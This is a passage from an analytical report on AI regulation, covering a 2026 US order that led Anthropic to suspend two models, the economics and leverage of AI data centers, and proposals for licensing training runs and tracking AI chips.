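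The government had not asked for a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day because it could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign. Its other models stayed available. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* that only users outside the United States had lost access, but Anthropic's statement contradicts this.

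The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. These controls were written for goods and know-how that leave the country, but American rules also count showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An order can therefore apply to an engineer working in San Francisco. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so managers as well as the company had a reason to obey, as at a British nuclear site.

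The government could cut off access to the models without having to seal a plant. Anthropic had kept the weights to itself and sold access over the internet, so customers could not use either model once the company closed their accounts. Its headquarters, most of its managers and much of its business were within reach of American courts. Anthropic had never needed permission to run the models, but the government could make it a crime to keep offering them.

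The directive's terms did not stop American employees from using the models inside the company. A developer may benefit from a model that can help with AI research even without releasing it. A power to stop customers from using a model is therefore much narrower than a reactor regulator's power to keep the plant off.

The News reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

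### Austria's invitation

While the order was in force, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, suggested that Anthropic should move to Europe. He wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, proposing that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". The Express Tribune carried Reuters' report of the letter on 28 June under the title *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Pröll offered legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that he thought would suit the company. He did not explain how Anthropic could make the move and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible.

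The Decoder called the idea unrealistic, for reasons unrelated to the size of the file. The letter asked only for a review, which the Commission was unlikely to pursue. The Decoder considers Anthropic a patriotic company, and US intelligence reportedly uses its models. The Trump administration had also shown that it would retaliate against companies that crossed it. This is one outlet's assessment, but the obstacles it lists are hard to dismiss. Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment.

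The order itself was another obstacle, because sending the weights of Fable 5 to a European subsidiary would have given foreign nationals access to the model, which the government had just forbidden. Copying the file to Vienna would have taken minutes, but it would have broken the law Anthropic was trying to escape. Anthropic would also have needed chips there, and the buildings and power to run them. Its American staff, investors and customers would still have been within the government's reach.

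A developer that wanted to leave would therefore have to move its people and business, as well as its weights, before a refusal. Pröll's offer came after the order. Rig owners in the Gulf of Mexico had more freedom, because the drilling moratorium did not forbid them to take their rigs elsewhere.

Customers can leave more easily than developers can. The Decoder reports AI investor Xiaoyin Qu's suggestion that European companies run Chinese open models on their own chips and so keep control of them. A refusal that drives customers to such a model may reduce the use of Fable 5 without reducing the hazard, just as tankers that avoid European ports still carry oil elsewhere. The Decoder doubts that this would free Europe, since Chinese developers could change their licenses or stop publishing their best models. But nobody can recall a model that European companies have already downloaded.

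### How much three weeks can prove

Supporters of the license view can reasonably cite the June order as evidence. Anthropic had no fixed plant, such as a reactor, that the order could leave idle, and it could physically have moved the weights at any time. Yet it stopped serving both models within hours. Neither was restarted abroad, and reports of the episode mention no court overruling the government. The law made the difference, as it did when EDF received opposite decisions in Maryland and Somerset.

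The order was a mild test, however, because Anthropic was unlikely to defy it. Its chief executive had asked two days earlier for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and the company complied at once. The government withdrew the order after 18 days. Because the letter never specified the concern, outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had resolved it or the government had changed its mind. If the concern remained, the order failed the last part of the test for a refusal that sticks, although it was the government that gave way.

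The short duration may also explain why nobody left, since most of the rigs idled in the Gulf stayed for the first few months too. Anthropic stayed in the United States for the 18 days, but that is very weak evidence of what it, or a less cooperative developer, would do if the government kept its best model off the market for a year.

The episode shows that a government can switch off a model quickly when the developer keeps the weights, serves customers from computers it controls and obeys the law. It does not show what the government could have made Anthropic change in return for permission, because the order came with no public demand. NOPSEMA's order to Shell over Prelude is a better example of that kind of power.

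If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, the same letter, arriving three days later, would have been too late. The company could have closed its own service, but people with a copy of the weights and enough chips could have kept the model running.

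## How far data centers give AI regulators a fixed site

Running a copied model takes chips, and training the next one takes tens of thousands of them in buildings with enough electricity. A large AI data center is therefore more like a fixed plant than a model is. It covers hundreds of acres and draws as much power as a city, and its owner can't tow it away. But the owner can truck out the computers, which make up most of its cost.

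### What a gigawatt costs, and which part can leave

The industry measures data centers by the power they draw. Each advanced chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling, so a gigawatt can run about 500,000 chips. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. He was describing his own sales, and prices have moved since, so the figures are only a rough guide. The middle of his range leaves about $20 billion for everything else. Property consultants estimate that a building with its electrical and cooling equipment costs around $11 million a megawatt, or $11 billion for a gigawatt. The remaining $9 billion or so would have to cover land, other computers, and grid upgrades or a private power plant.

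The chips wear out, or at least become outdated, much sooner than the building. Cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, and in 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five. A building and its transformers can last for decades. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

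The outside values in this table are invented, on the assumption that an owner could resell new chips for 80% of their price but recover little from the rest of the data center beyond the land and some of the equipment.

| Part of a one-gigawatt data center | Cost | Outside value | Sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings, cooling, power supply | $20 billion | $3 billion | $17 billion |
| Chips and the equipment that connects them | $35 billion | $28 billion | $7 billion |
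| Total | $55 billion | $31 billion | $24 billion |

Suppose the data center costs $55 billion to build and will earn $70 billion after running costs. Before building it, the owner will accept demands costing up to $15 billion. Afterwards, the owner could still recover $31 billion by putting the assets to use elsewhere, so the limit rises to $39 billion. If the chips had no value elsewhere, the owner could recover only $3 billion, and the limit would be $67 billion. The chips account for almost two-thirds of the cost but less than a third of the sunk cost, so a regulator gets much less bargaining power from this data center than it would from a reactor at the same price.

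These limits assume that the regulator shuts down the whole site. If it only bars one developer from training models there, the landlord can rent the halls to another tenant, as the owner of the printing press could turn to a second publisher. The landlord will then pay very little to keep its first tenant.

The limit also falls quickly. After three years the chips might sell for a fifth of their price, or $7 billion, and the data center might have $25 billion left to earn from them. Selling at a profit would be harder, but the limit would still drop to 25 − 10, or $15 billion, because less income is at stake. By the fifth or sixth year the owner must buy another $35 billion of chips to stay competitive. It hasn't spent that money yet and can send the new chips anywhere, so the building is the only investment a refusal would tie up at that point.

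### The wait for electricity

Chips keep their value elsewhere only if a building with enough electricity is ready for them. If $35 billion of chips last five years, they lose about $7 billion of value a year, or $19 million a day, even while switched off. If the owner in the example had to store its chips for a year, their value elsewhere would fall from $28 billion to about $21 billion, and the most the owner would accept would rise from $39 billion to $46 billion.

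A wait of that length is plausible. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia, warned that its largest new customers might wait up to seven years to be connected. Anthropic has listed delays in power connections among the risks to its expansion, along with legal challenges and shortages of chips and equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees American electricity markets, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). If those reforms shorten the wait, they will make a lost site easier to replace.

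Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put about 100,000 Nvidia chips into an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and brought in gas turbines on trailers. It said the work took 122 days. An owner that can get turbines and an empty factory is therefore less tied to its current site than the grid queue suggests, though gas turbines also have a waiting list.

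### Who loses when a site closes

An AI data center has no equivalent of a nuclear plant's licensed operator. One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may run the site for an AI developer that owns none of it.

Anthropic rents almost all its computing power. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. It filed the prospectus for its initial public offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. By 10 November, when it amended the prospectus, its leases and purchase commitments came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. About half, $451.6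 billion, falls due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

If a regulator closed one of these buildings, most of the loss would probably fall on Anthropic's suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Nscale, which is due to supply up to $44.6 billion of capacity, can bill Anthropic only for what it delivers, and either side can end most of the $41.3 billion contract with another supplier, Lambda, if Lambda does not secure the lease on its building in time. About $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion in commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities or regulatory approval (Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026)). Anthropic would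 still lose capacity, and it says it already has too little to meet demand. But it has written software to spread its work across several suppliers' chips, so it could move much of that work to sites that stayed open.

The owners of the chips have some protection too. In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount still owed, Broadcom will make up the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if Anthropic owed $10 billion and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion. This guarantee sets a minimum on what the new company would recover if Anthropic stopped paying,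 however little the equipment sold for.

Broadcom has reason to worry about that price. The chips are TPUs, which Broadcom makes to Google's design, and a credit analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers them harder to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Like the Tastee-Freeze machines, they can be moved anywhere but are worth less outside a small group of users.

Refusing Anthropic's models while leaving the buildings open would hurt the company much more. Infobae reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it does not use their capacity, and can cancel only if the supplier commits a serious breach. Its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times last quarter's revenue of about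 $17 billion. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit, enough for about two years at that rate. The payments then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

These debts are like sunk capital, since Anthropic can't get out of most of them, but they aren't tied to any particular place. Any government that can cut off a large part of Anthropic's revenue can use them as leverage. The debts make the company likely to accept expensive conditions to keep its models on sale, and they give its suppliers a reason to lobby on its behalf. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and together with Microsoft they sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Broadcom could owe as much as $43 billion under its guarantee.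 Douglas's white elephant was a single reactor, whereas an official who refused Anthropic's best model for a year would put some of the largest companies and banks in the United States at risk of losses.

### Refusing to let a model train, and refusing to let it run

Closing a large data center can delay the next model, but it can't stop all use of a finished one, because a single user, or a criminal with a stolen copy, can run it on a few chips. A company with millions of customers has to run many copies at once, so it needs large data centers. A regulator that controlled those sites could therefore end most commercial use of a model, even if copies survived elsewhere.

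Most of Anthropic's computing power goes to developing models. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's prospectus that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 on paying customers, and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of its models. If a regulator banned training, Anthropic could switch some of those chips to serving customers, who it says want more than it can supply. The regulator would then have to tell banned training apart from permitted use in the same building.

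Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting large-scale training by restricting the cables between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chip answering a user's question sends out only text. An inspector could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but restrict the connections out of each group. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing equipment, though someone would have to visit the site to check that nobody had added a cable.

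The method, and any rule aimed at large sites, depend on training runs having to happen in one place, which is becoming less true. Chips normally combine their results after every small step of training, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a training method in which each cluster of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the accumulated changes, so slower connections between distant sites are good enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Twenty such clusters would have 100,000 chips in total, and at 2 kilowatts a chip, each cluster would draw about 10 megawatts, which is small for a modern data center.

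Better algorithms weaken the regulator's position even without any hidden network, because a developer could reach the same capability in a much smaller building. At the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take 5,000 in a little under three years. At the fastest, that will happen in about nine months. Both figures assume the same type of chip running for the same length of time.

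Barnett proposes several ways to deal with distributed training. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring starts, or ask internet providers to watch for suspicious traffic between sites, though he thinks a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic. He considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, so his plan also restricts research that would make training more efficient, whereas nuclear regulators can keep a reactor shut without stopping physicists from publishing.

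The rules now in force deal only with training. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold for extra duties, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, counts only the computing used to train a model. A developer can get more out of a smaller model by letting it work longer on each question or try many answers. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model used more computing to answer. Shifting computing from training to use lets a developer stay under a training threshold, but a model that needs a lot of computing for each dangerous task is harder to misuse on a few chips.

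### Texas, Tucson and Memphis

Officials have already begun to block or delay data centers, with the largest intervention in Texas. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulators and ERCOT, the main grid operator, to stop approving connections for new data centers until they had audited the projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Abbott described this as a pause on all new data centers, but ERCOT said it had authority to stop only grid connections of at least 75 megawatts. The order therefore did not cover smaller sites, sites with their own power plants, or the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid.

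On 21 September Abbott extended the order to the state's environmental agency, which stopped issuing air and water permits for data centers. This affected many projects with private power plants, which need air permits. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the audit covers more than 400 data centers and that ERCOT expected to complete it in December. The order has no fixed end date, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). New rules would also require developers to make a non-refundable payment and provide a large financial guarantee before they connect to the grid, increasing the money they have sunk before a data center opens.

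So far the Texas order has delayed projects without cancelling them, and existing data centers continue to run. Like the drilling moratorium in the Gulf, it applies to careful and careless companies alike, and developers who aren't tied to Texas can build in another state. Its 75-megawatt limit is part of a rule about the grid and is poorly suited to concerns about AI models. A site just under the limit could hold about 37,000 chips, while Barnett's estimate of the number needed to train a frontier model starts at 10,000.

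In Tucson, Arizona, the city's refusal was final, but the developer could go ahead without the city's approval. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a data center called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water for cooling. Residents had objected mainly to its water and electricity use. The site was in the surrounding county, which had already approved the project. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, switched to air cooling, which needs much less water but generally uses more electricity. In December 2025 the state's utility regulators approved an agreement for the local power company to supply the data center, and it went forward on the same land.

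A company can put a data center's power supply under a different regulator, as xAI did in Memphis. xAI first ran gas turbines there without air permits, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment. Environmental lawyers counted up to 35 of them in the spring of 2025, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened to sue over the pollution. In July the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. For its second Memphis data center, xAI set up turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where officials let it run them as temporary equipment for up to a year without a permit. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026.

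Nobody had refused xAI's data center, so we can't tell from the case whether a refusal would have stuck. But the case does show that a data center's power supply need not stay in one place. Turbines on trailers could go to the state with easier rules, and power lines could carry the electricity back to the chips and the building, which never moved.

In all three places the objections concerned power, water, noise or air. The Texas audit covers developers' electricity and water use, cooling, lighting, traffic, tax incentives and ownership, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* (2026). It does not cover what models the chips will train. A developer could satisfy every objection by building a quiet, air-cooled data center with its own clean power, and then use it to train a dangerous model.

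Unlike a model, a data center has neighbors who live with its downsides and can attend a hearing. Their opposition can slow the whole industry down. But residents who want cleaner air have no particular reason to support a regulator who refuses a site because of what a model might do on another continent, and some will want the jobs and taxes. A safety regulator would have to win their support by making its own case for refusal.

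### Permission to train

Several researchers want governments to use data centers to regulate the models directly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest to copying nuclear licensing. Under his plan, developers would at first have to notify the government before a large training run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, and eventually they would need the regulator's approval. Auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centers were using their chips, and inspectors could visit to check the reports. If a company refused to take part, the government would not let it accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run.

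This would place the decision before most of the money is spent on a particular model, as Douglas wanted for the reactor on Lake Erie. The restriction on chips also resembles the American restriction on deliveries of enriched uranium. Belfield thinks the scheme is practical because only five to ten very large companies would need close attention. He concedes that it would be much less attractive if algorithms became far more efficient or distributed training improved, and both have been happening.

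A lighter option is to require cloud companies to check who their large customers are and what they intend to do, as banks must check theirs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks this could be ready soon. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied identity checks to some foreign customers and required reports on very large clusters, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Cloud companies already record chip use and power consumption for billing. In one set of tests, software that examined such records recognized AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model.

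Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested this kind of software against customers who try to disguise their work. A customer that one cloud company refuses can go to another country or divide its work among several companies, none of which would see enough to raise an alarm unless they shared their records. In Anthropic's case, the bigger cloud companies are also investors, which gives them a reason not to look too closely.

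Barnett's stricter plan would have governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and check each other's compliance. Existing models could continue to run. He acknowledges that major powers would be unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections today, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted them for nuclear weapons. The plan would give regulators the fixed sites they now lack by legally confining the chips to those data centers, but only for as long as the governments kept to the agreement.

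### Tracking the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend that regulators concentrate on the chips, even though chips can be moved and a data center can't. A fixed site gives regulators less control because distributed training lets many sites work as one, and a government could hide a data center from inspectors. The chips do the computation, and very few companies can make them. Belfield found that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear suppliers agree to control, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A regulator could start counting chips as they leave the factory.

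The simplest way to keep count of chips is to send inspectors to record those in each data center and install cameras that would show if anyone removed them. A more ambitious method would check each chip's location by having servers at known locations send it a message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometers of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

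Engineers have also proposed chips that stop working without permission. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small circuits on each chip hold an allowance that runs down as the chip calculates and is renewed only when the owner obtains a new authorization. The circuits would take up less than 1% of the chip. Such chips would change the bargaining more than any rule about buildings could. A chip that needed the regulator's authorization would be worth almost nothing to an owner who had been refused one, wherever it was taken, so the owner could not escape a refusal by moving the chip, just as a reactor's owner cannot escape one by moving the reactor. In the earlier example, the chips' outside value would fall from $28 billion towards zero, and the limit would rise from $39 billion towards $67 billion.

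No such chip exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the technology, and another 4 years to put enough of the new chips into use. The shortest schedule is therefore five and a half years. If algorithms improved by only a factor of 3 each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would by then take about 240. Whether this matters depends on how much computing a truly dangerous model needs, which nobody knows.

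Barnett thinks chips already sold would be considerably harder to track than new ones, since smuggled chips leave no reliable records and governments may keep some in military sites that they won't open to inspectors. He wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and let them rent computing power instead, which would keep most chips in a few large data centers. Replacing chips every five or six years would gradually bring most commercial computing under any new system. But a data center can retire a chip because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and the old chip can still run a copied model.
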